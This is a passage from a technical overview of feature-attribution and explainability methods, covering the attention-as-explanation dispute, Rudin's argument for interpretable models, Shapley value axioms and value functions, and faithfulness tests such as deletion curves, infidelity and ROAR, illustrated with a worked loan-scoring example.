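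Looking inside a network may not settle the matter, because its computation can have several correct descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the same "exactly one" function as the bankruptcy circuits. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every part. They took two candidate algorithms, changed an intermediate value in each, made the matching change in the network and compared the outputs. The outputs matched every time for both algorithms, and each algorithm could be located in several groups of units. They also found many smaller parts of the network that compute the function unaided, and a single part could have several valid interpretations in terms of logical steps.

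An auditor who applied these criteria could therefore report either algorithm as the one the network runs. Méloux and colleagues discuss either adopting stricter criteria or accepting any description that correctly predicts what the network will do and how it responds to changes. The second response would satisfy the engineer, but if one valid description included the estimate of sex and another did not, it would not satisfy the person who objects to that step.

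### The 2019 dispute over attention

An earlier debate was about whether attention weights, a visible part of a network's internal computation, could serve as an explanation. Many language networks compute these weights to set how much each word's internal representation counts in the next step. The weights add up to 1, and researchers often displayed them as a map of the words responsible for the output.

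Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In networks that read the text in both directions, the average correlation for each task ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. They also changed the attention weights of a trained network and left everything else alone. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same output.

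A likely reason is that such a network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's representation, so the representation of "was" can also contain information about "waste". In simpler networks that process each word separately, the average correlations were higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention is only one of several ways a word can influence the output.

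Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They proposed four tests, one of which trains a complete network to use different attention while making similar predictions. Where they found such attention, it performed poorly on a simple diagnostic task, which suggested that the original weights contained useful information. This is compatible with the earlier result, because attention weights can contain information about the computation and still be a poor guide to which words the output depends on. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

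### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

If faithfulness is so hard to pin down, one remedy is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this case. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for people to understand or whose owner keeps it secret. Her main argument has four premises:

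1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first model's behaviour.
2. If the second model matched the first everywhere, it could replace it. A simpler model that cannot replace it must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. People cannot tell which explanations are the wrong ones. If one in ten is wrong, they cannot trust any of them, or the black box either.
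4. In most high-stakes settings, a model that people can read directly would be about as accurate.

She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable themselves.

LIME fits the first two premises well. With a very wide kernel, its linear model of the loan formula gives short history and high credit use 2 points each and has a constant of −1. This model is wrong by 1 point for all sixteen combinations of features. Other weights would change the errors but could not eliminate them all, because no weighted sum can reproduce an effect that occurs only when two features are present together.

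Shapley values fit less well, because they are not a second model. The value of 2 for short history is the correct average over the 24 orders, even though nobody could rebuild the loan formula from it. The second premise therefore does not show that such scores are false. Rudin also objects that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, and this objection does apply. Her example is a photograph of a husky. A map of which parts of the image the network uses is nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so it cannot explain why the network gave one label rather than the other.

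Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Two models can agree about nearly everyone in a dataset but disagree about a hypothetical person who differs from a real one only in race. An explanation faithful to the function has to be right about hypothetical people too, and closely matching the recorded scores does not guarantee this.

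### The reply from idealisation

Scientists regularly explain things with descriptions they know to be inaccurate. A physicist may ignore air resistance when explaining how an object falls, which works well for a stone but would work badly for a feather. Philosophers of science call these deliberate simplifications idealisations. Similarly, an explanation of a model could omit and simplify a great deal and still be right about whatever a particular decision depends on.

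Jacovi and Goldberg argue similarly. They accept Rudin's second premise, that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. But they expect every method to fail a test that demands perfection, and they regard further proofs of failure as unproductive. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness and establish for which tasks, or for which regions of the input space, a method is faithful enough to use. This would answer Rudin's third premise, because a reader who knew where the explanation was wrong could rely on it elsewhere. However, Jacovi and Goldberg left the measures for others to develop. A loan officer with a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it is wrong, unlike the physicist, who knows that feathers are the exception.

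Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a model is not interpretable just because its designers say it is. Researchers once described attention as inherently interpretable, for example. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore test explanations from models called interpretable in the same way as any others.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin's fourth premise is a claim about data, which she limits mainly to tables with meaningful features. Her strongest example is a list of three rules that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, using only age and the number of past crimes. Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed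 by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. The accuracy of the readable pneumonia model also supports the premise.

These examples all rely on features that already mean something to people. Text is harder, because a single word seldom has a fixed bearing on the output. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs reported an attempt to build interpretability into a language model during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

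- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change in output that the scores imply and $\Delta\ell$ is the change that actually occurs, then $|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the interventions, so that its response is more than a guess about unfamiliar input.

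Whether an attribution agrees with the model depends on which interventions we consider. For the loan applicant, removing high credit use alone lowers the score by 4, which the gradient predicts correctly and the Shapley value does not. Removing the short history as well still lowers the score by 4 in total. The two Shapley values add up to that total, but the two gradients add up to 8.

To meet the validity condition for words, Madsen and colleagues trained their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in text in which a mask had replaced some of the words. The mask therefore became a familiar sign that a word is missing, and it serves as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. For the internal computation, they inserted a layer that expresses the model's state just before the output as a sum of concepts. More than 33,000 of the concepts have labels, about three times as many have none, and a remainder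 holds whatever the concepts miss. The output layer is linear, so the score $\ell_y$ of each possible next word $y$ splits exactly:

$$\ell_y = \text{labelled concepts} + \text{unlabelled concepts} + \text{remainder}.$$

Agreement is exact for this last step, because removing a concept's term changes $\ell_y$ by the size of that term. The split does not explain how the network computed the concepts from the words.

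After the second stage of training, concepts, including unlabelled ones, accounted for about 88% of the size of the terms. A language model judge rated how well the concepts' labels matched the words they promote, giving an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Madsen and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adding a concept to its internal state. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they added them. They attribute this to a breach of validity, since training had not included such additions. After they included some in the second stage, the average score for how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

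The evidence is weaker for scores on input words. Madsen and colleagues report no test of whether these scores predict the effect of masking a word. Training also exposed the model to whole words and whole masks, whereas Integrated Gradients computes gradients at blends of the two.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, against a mean of 45.4 for five comparable models. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap overstates how much interpretability lowers scores, by an unknown amount.

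Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They found that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, and no penalty that grows with model size. But the layer made up about 89% of the smallest networks, compared with 4% of Steerling-8B. This worsened the smallest models' performance and made the improvement with scale look steeper, so the trend is uncertain evidence of how much the layer would reduce performance in much larger models.

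## What the axioms behind attributions guarantee

There is no known correct attribution for a neural network to check a method's scores against, so defenders of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients argue from axioms. They list properties that any reasonable way of dividing a prediction among the input features should have, then prove that only one method of a certain kind has them all. This proof is enough to justify the method if the properties are the right ones.

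### Four axioms and one division

Shapley's theorem concerns the set function $v$ in his formula, where $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present and $N$ is the set of all features. The axioms are:

1. Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to the whole change in output, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
2. Symmetry: features that always make the same difference get the same score. If $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every group $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
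3. Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
4. Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two set functions are the same weighted sum of their scores, $\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\phi_i(v) + \beta\phi_i(w)$.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the task, since attribution aims to divide the whole difference between a prediction and its starting point. They defend linearity by arguing that attribution forces a linear description onto the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure already there. For example, if a bank averages the outputs of two models, each feature's attribution for the average is the average of its attributions for the two models. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes as coveted both the control that the axioms give and the uniqueness that follows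 from them.

The loan example shows why the axioms allow only one division. Its score is the sum of $4hu$, $3d$ and $2.5q$, and linearity lets us divide each term separately. Delinquency and inquiries make no difference to $4hu$, so they get none of it under the dummy axiom. Short history and high credit use are interchangeable in that term, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares must add up to 4 by efficiency, which makes each 2. In the same way, delinquency gets all 3 points from its term and inquiries get all 2.5 from theirs.

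Shapley's proof extends this to every set function. Any $v$ with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a sum of terms, each of which contributes an amount $c_T$ when all the features in some group $T$ are present and nothing otherwise. The axioms split each amount equally among the members of its group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

A bank that accepts the axioms and a set function therefore cannot adjust the division in its own favour. But the joint 4 points are split equally because of the symmetry axiom, not because of how the two features combine.

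The case for Shapley values is strongest when the model has no joint terms. Suppose the model is additive, $f(x) = b_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, and absent features take baseline values $x'_i$. Switching on feature $i$ then changes the output by $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$, whichever other features are already present. The Shapley value averages these identical changes, so it is exactly the feature's effect. If the model is also linear and absent features instead take random values from the data, the score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. Dividing the score by the applicant's distance from the average, $x_i - \mu_i$, gives the weight.

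*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) restates a uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom is either a path method, which adds up slopes along a route from the baseline to the input, or a weighted average of path methods. Integrated Gradients is the only single path method that also preserves symmetry. Baseline Shapley values also satisfy these axioms, as an average over the routes that switch one feature at a time.

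Both methods thus satisfy the same list of axioms but can still disagree. Suppose risk is the cube of total debt, and an applicant owes 1 on a card and 2 on a car, giving a risk of 27. Integrated Gradients assigns 9 to the card and 18 to the car, in proportion to the debts, whereas Baseline Shapley assigns 10 and 17. Proportionality in such cases is one of the further axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi consider. Another is demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature can never lower the output, raising it never lowers its score. Baseline Shapley always satisfies demand monotonicity and Integrated Gradients can violate it, so the choice of method depends on which axioms one wants to hold.

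### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley's theorem takes $v$ as given, so the analyst still has to define the output when a feature is absent. Two definitions dominate the literature:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \quad \text{(conditional)},$$
$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S})\big] \quad \text{(interventional)}.$$

The conditional version leaves out an applicant's credit use by averaging the model's output over customers who share her other features. The interventional version keeps her other features, replaces her credit use with that of customers drawn at random from the whole population, and averages the outputs. The two versions agree if the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Baseline Shapley is the interventional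 version with a single reference case instead of random draws.

Many other definitions exist, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight in their fraud study. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because these definitions differ, the uniqueness result is no reason to prefer any one set of scores.

### A feature that the model never uses

The model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ returns its first feature and ignores the second. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, perhaps because the bank stores the same fact in two columns. Both features average 0 and equal 1 for this applicant.

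| Features present | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ is present alone. Under the conditional definition, we can infer from $x_2 = 1$ that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature comes first then gets the full point, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. Under the interventional definition, $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

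The conditional scores credit $x_2$, which the model does not use, without violating the dummy axiom. Janzing and colleagues work through a version of this example and explain that the axiom applies to $v$, not to $f$. Adding $x_2$ to the empty group raises the conditional $v$ from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ is not a dummy in $v$ even though $f$ ignores it. Shapley's theorem still holds, but it does not give the guarantee about the model that a reader would expect.

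Interventional scores avoid this, but computing them can mean running the model on inputs that never occur. To find $v$ with only $x_2$ present, the calculation fixes $x_2$ at 1 while $x_1$ varies. If the two possible values are 1 and −1, these inputs include $(-1, 1)$. This does no harm if the model is $x_1$, but training could equally have produced $11x_1 - 10x_2$, which gives the same output for every real applicant. Its interventional scores are 11 and −10, while its conditional scores are still 0.5 and 0.5. The interventional scores describe the formula correctly, including its behaviour on inputs that never occur.

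### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional definition on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values entered into the program. An applicant's real credit history may be related to her income in complicated ways, but anyone can change the entry for one without changing the other. They ask what the program would do after such a change, and the only causal fact needed to answer this is that the inputs cause the output. Conditioning on an entry instead mixes its effect with the effects of other entries correlated with it.

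Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional definition. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. A company that had removed a feature for fairness could therefore receive a report that seemed to show the model using it. The estimates are also fragile. If no other record shares any of a patient's exact values, knowing one value identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

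Sarpong and Commey report, however, that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management. Their reason was that evaluating the model on implausible combinations of inputs, as interventional values do, can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features, as the scores of 11 and −10 illustrate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that both kinds of value have serious problems, because conditional values require an extra model of how the features are related and interventional values depend on the model's behaviour outside its data. It also describes a disagreement about whether a feature can influence a prediction through other features that the model does use. Those who think it can regard the credit for $x_2$ as a merit.

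Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose that the choice should depend on the purpose. In their first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the population average. The log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

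That result follows from algebra. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional score $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exactly the fall in log-odds from setting it to its average. Setting the highest-scoring features to their averages first must therefore lower the log-odds fastest. The experiment illustrates what interventional scores mean for a linear model, but it is not independent evidence that they help applicants.

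The second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests wants to know about the disease and cares little which of several equally good models was fitted. Interventional scores also improved when the researchers replaced the lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

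Because conditional scores share credit in this way, they no longer recover the coefficients of even a linear model. Chen and colleagues consider $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with features that average 0 and have equal variance. If the features are independent, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third have correlation $\rho$, their conditional scores become $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, and both approach 2.5 as the two features become duplicates. Their interventional scores stay at 2 and 3.

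Chen and colleagues point out that a model may depend on an excluded sensitive characteristic through correlated features, and that a conditional score for the characteristic can reveal this in an audit. Sundararajan and Najmi consider such a score a false alarm. Both are right, because the score shows that the prediction carries information about the characteristic, but not that the model has it as an input. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor can avoid the ambiguity by measuring the correlation directly.

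Researchers can also rewrite the axioms to suit a definition of absence. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates them for the model $f$ and the data density $p$ together. Its dummy axiom guarantees that a feature scores zero only if neither $f$ nor $p$ depends on it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another definition of absence, which fills in absent features using knowledge of how features cause one another.

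The interventional approach is now more common in practice. Whitehouse and colleagues report that recent research and the most widely used software have adopted it, as have SHAP's developers. The choice does not always matter much. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) ranked the 13 features of a model that predicts whether students will answer correctly. The rankings had correlations of at least 0.989 across data splits, random seeds and two ways of handling absent features, even though several features were strongly correlated. However, these rankings average over many predictions, and scores for a single student could differ more.

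### When the deciding feature scores zero

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors object to SHAP on grounds that apply even when all features are independent and the conditional and interventional definitions therefore agree. They start from sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that fixing the values of those features guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

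*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) contains an example that can be restated in terms of a loan. A model gives every existing customer a score of 1. New customers get 1.5 if they have moved house recently and −0.5 if they have not. The applicant is an existing customer who has recently moved. Her customer status alone guarantees her score, so her status is relevant and her move is irrelevant.

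If all four combinations are equally likely, the average score is 0.75. Among existing customers the average is 1, and among people who have moved it is 1.25. Adding customer status first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after the move lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so customer status has a Shapley value of 0. The move adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.25. Her customer status alone determined her score, but a reader would conclude from these values that only the move mattered. With a fixed baseline of a new customer who has not moved, the move still gets more credit than customer status, 1 compared with 0.5.

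The effect can be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the new customers' scores with $1+2\alpha$ and $1-6\alpha$, and the Shapley values become 0 for the relevant feature and $\alpha$ for the irrelevant one. The effect also doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with the same fault in a continuous model whose output can change only at a limited rate. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, some yes-or-no model gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero score.

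The Shapley values in these examples satisfy every axiom. The move is not a dummy, because it affects the scores of new customers. The dummy axiom assigns zero to any feature that never makes a difference, but a feature may also get zero because it makes large differences that cancel. The Shapley values correctly divide the gap between this applicant's score and the average, but they mislead a reader who takes them to show which features determined the score. Earlier work encouraged that reading by treating a zero as a sign of no contribution.

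### Repairs that change what absence means

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, so they change it and keep Shapley's rule. In their main proposal, $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Customer status then gets a score of 1 and the move gets 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, consider this too coarse, because two groups of features may both fail to guarantee a decision even though one comes much closer. They look at altered inputs that reverse the decision without any unnecessary changes, and let $v(S)$ measure how many of these inputs fixing the features in $S$ rules out.

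In the original loan example, suppose again that the bank refuses applicants with a score of 6 or more, and that each feature is either 0 or 1. Any of three minimal changes would get the applicant with a score of 9.5 approved: removing the short history, removing the high credit use, or removing both the delinquency and the inquiries.

| Feature | Shapley value of the score | Based on sufficiency | Based on excluded alterations |
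|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| High credit use | 2 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both repairs reverse the ranking. A group of fixed features guarantees refusal only if it includes both short history and high credit use, and those two plus either of the other features are enough. The repaired scores explain the refusal, while the ordinary Shapley values explain the number 9.5. All three columns satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, each for its own set function.

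The repaired scores add up to 1 and no longer divide the prediction in its own units, so a reader cannot tell from them that delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds. Sufficiency can also be hard to check. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the sufficiency scores is NP-hard for some kinds of logical circuit, so no fast general algorithm is likely to exist. Ordinary SHAP scores for the same circuits take only polynomial time. Huang and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time on decision trees. For more complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only within a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passes may fail on an input outside the sample.

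In the 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare the rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP software, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap was 0.84 for decision trees on a small flower dataset, 0.05 for boosted trees on an insurance dataset with 85 features, and 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP need reassessment. The low overlap shows that SHAP's ranking is a poor guide to sufficiency, but it undermines a finding only if the finding was about sufficiency. Many researchers use SHAP to find out how much each feature moved a prediction away from the average.

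### What "satisfies the axioms" tells a reader

If a bank states that its attributions satisfy the Shapley axioms, a reader learns that the scores divide some quantity completely and by a consistent rule. To learn anything about the model, she also needs to know the value function, including the data or baseline it uses. The bank's statement would be true of all three columns in the table above, and of both answers for the duplicated feature.

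Once she knows that the scores are interventional, or use a fixed baseline, she can safely infer that the model uses any feature whose exactly computed score is not zero. With conditional scores, a feature can have a nonzero score even if the model does not use it. Under either definition, a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature, since its effects may have cancelled, as they did for the existing customer. Two features with equal scores are not necessarily interchangeable either. Under $4hu^2$, short history and high credit use both have a Baseline Shapley value of 2, but halving the first lowers the applicant's score by 2 and halving the second lowers it by 3.

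If the bank also discloses that the model is additive, she can infer much more, because each baseline score is then the exact effect of moving that feature to its baseline value. The disclosure justifies this inference, not the axioms, and impossibility theorems limit what she could infer without the disclosure. An auditor can take a nonzero interventional score for postcode as proof that a lending model uses postcodes, though the model may use them only on combinations of inputs that no applicant has. To show that the model ignores postcodes, the auditor would have to inspect the model or vary the postcode across many applications.

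## How faithfulness is tested and why the tests disagree

The axioms constrain how a method divides a prediction, but they do not guarantee that the scores match what the model does in a given case, so researchers also test attributions by experiment. Most tests alter the input, run the model again and compare the change in output with the scores. Others alter the model or use artificial data with a known right answer. All of these tests measure only how well the scores match the model, so a good result does not show that the explanation would help anyone.

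For the loan applicant, the gradient ranks short history and high credit use joint first, while the Shapley values rank delinquency first and inquiries second. Both are correct calculations on the same formula, so if a test scores one as more faithful, the difference must come from how the test works.

### Removing or keeping the top features

Two common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets in which people have marked the snippets of text that support each answer. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction and $R$ the set of features that an explanation picks out. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without those features and $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, who built the collection, defined

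$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

High comprehensiveness is better, because it means that removing the named features lowered the predicted probability. Low sufficiency is better, because it means that the named features alone give almost the same probability as the full input. Neither measure has a fixed threshold for a good explanation, and researchers use them to compare explanations of the same prediction.

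An attribution scores every feature, so the analyst has to decide how many of the top ones to remove or keep. For the loan applicant, removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value of 0.

| Change to the application | Gradient's choice | Shapley choice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top feature: fall in score | 4 | 3 |
| Remove the top two: fall in score | 4 | 5.5 |
| Keep only the top feature: score left | 0 | 3 |
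| Keep only the top two: score left | 4 | 5.5 |
| Keep only the top three: score left | 7 | 5.5 |

When one feature is removed, the gradient looks more faithful than Shapley. Removing the gradient's choice, the short history, eliminates the whole joint effect of 4 points. Removing high credit use as well changes nothing, because the joint effect is already gone, and the Shapley choice then looks more faithful. Keeping only the short history leaves a score of 0, because a short history has no effect without high credit use.

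A deletion curve avoids fixing one number by removing the features in order and recording the output at each step. If $S_k$ contains the top $k$ features, the average fall over $L$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

This measure is usually called AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve. Over all four features, it is 4.9 for the gradient and 5.5 for the Shapley values, but the gradient scores higher if the analyst stops after one feature. For an insertion curve, the analyst instead starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the top features first. A quick rise in the output counts as a success.

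Researchers also process these curves differently. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), the deletion curve records the lowest output reached so far at each step, so it doesn't show when a removal raises the output. Deletion and insertion can also rank attribution methods differently, as *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found for models that label every pixel of an image. Maps that highlight broad areas tended to score better on insertion.

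Deleting one feature at a time also misses cases where features are redundant, as Delaunay (2026) points out in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* Suppose either of two symptoms is enough for a model to rate a patient as urgent, and the patient has both. Deleting either symptom alone leaves the rating unchanged, so each appears not to matter.

### Predicting the size of the change

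The deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), also uses their size. The analyst draws a change $I$ from some distribution, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual fall in output with the fall that the scores $\phi$ predict:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

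A value of 0 means that the scores predict every change in the distribution exactly.

If the analyst removes one feature of the loan application at a time, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. If she instead removes each of the sixteen possible combinations of features equally often, the gradient's infidelity rises to 4, while that of the Shapley values stays at 2. The gradient is now wrong whenever short history and high credit use are both removed, because it counts their joint 4 points twice. The Shapley values are wrong when exactly one of the two is removed.

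Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity, each for its own distribution of changes. Readers can therefore learn little from low infidelity without knowing which changes the analyst tried.

Faithfulness correlation is less strict, because the predicted falls only have to correlate with the real ones. The analyst removes random groups of a fixed size and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the group's scores. For single features of the loan application, the correlation is 1 for the gradient and −0.75 for the Shapley values. For groups of three, it is −0.92 for the gradient and 0.95 for the Shapley values. Every group of three includes short history or high credit use, so removing it always removes their joint 4 points, and the falls in output differ only according to whether the group includes delinquency and inquiries.

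### Inputs unlike any in training

All these tests run the model on altered inputs, and a model can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, which is called the out-of-distribution problem. If an image classifier fails on a photograph with half its pixels greyed out, it may have failed because it needed the missing pixels or because the altered image is unlike its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. Networks they trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with damaged images rather than from lost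 information.

An analyst can remove a word from a text by deleting it or replacing it with a mask token, and which is safer depends on how the model was trained. Delaunay notes that models trained only to continue ordinary text were never trained on mask tokens, whereas deletion at least leaves a run of real words. For Steerling-8B, the mask is safer because Madsen and colleagues included it in the training.

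In tests on large language models, *ICE* (2026) found that changing how words are removed moved faithfulness scores by up to 44 percentage points. It also compared attributions with random selections of words, and in 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the attribution did worse than chance. Filling the gaps with words from other texts makes the input look more natural, but the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones, which would make a faithful attribution look worse than it is.

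In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose the replacement by trial for models that read scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features, selected at random, and for each type of input kept the replacement that hurt the model's performance least. They reason that every replacement removes information, so extra damage probably comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the altered input. However, this rule may also favor a replacement that does little damage because it leaves some of the information in place.

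### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with unfamiliar inputs by retraining, in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets, and the researchers replace the top 10%, 30% or more with a constant. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure accuracy. To pass, a method must lower accuracy more than both a random ranking and one from an edge-detecting filter, neither of which depends on the model.

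On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining adds with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information. They deliberately ranked those four last, then removed features starting from the top of the ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features (75% of the total) and began on the informative ones.

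But the retrained network is no longer the one whose prediction needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the example of the duplicated bank column, the model returns $x_1$ and ignores its exact copy $x_2$, so a faithful attribution ranks $x_1$ first. If the bank removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model can use $x_2$ without losing accuracy, so the correct attribution gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance, and recommend looking for sudden drops in accuracy as the share of removed features grows.

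*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution traces a bird's outline precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and accuracy may stay high because the attribution was good. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that scores from ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, have a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

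### Randomising the model

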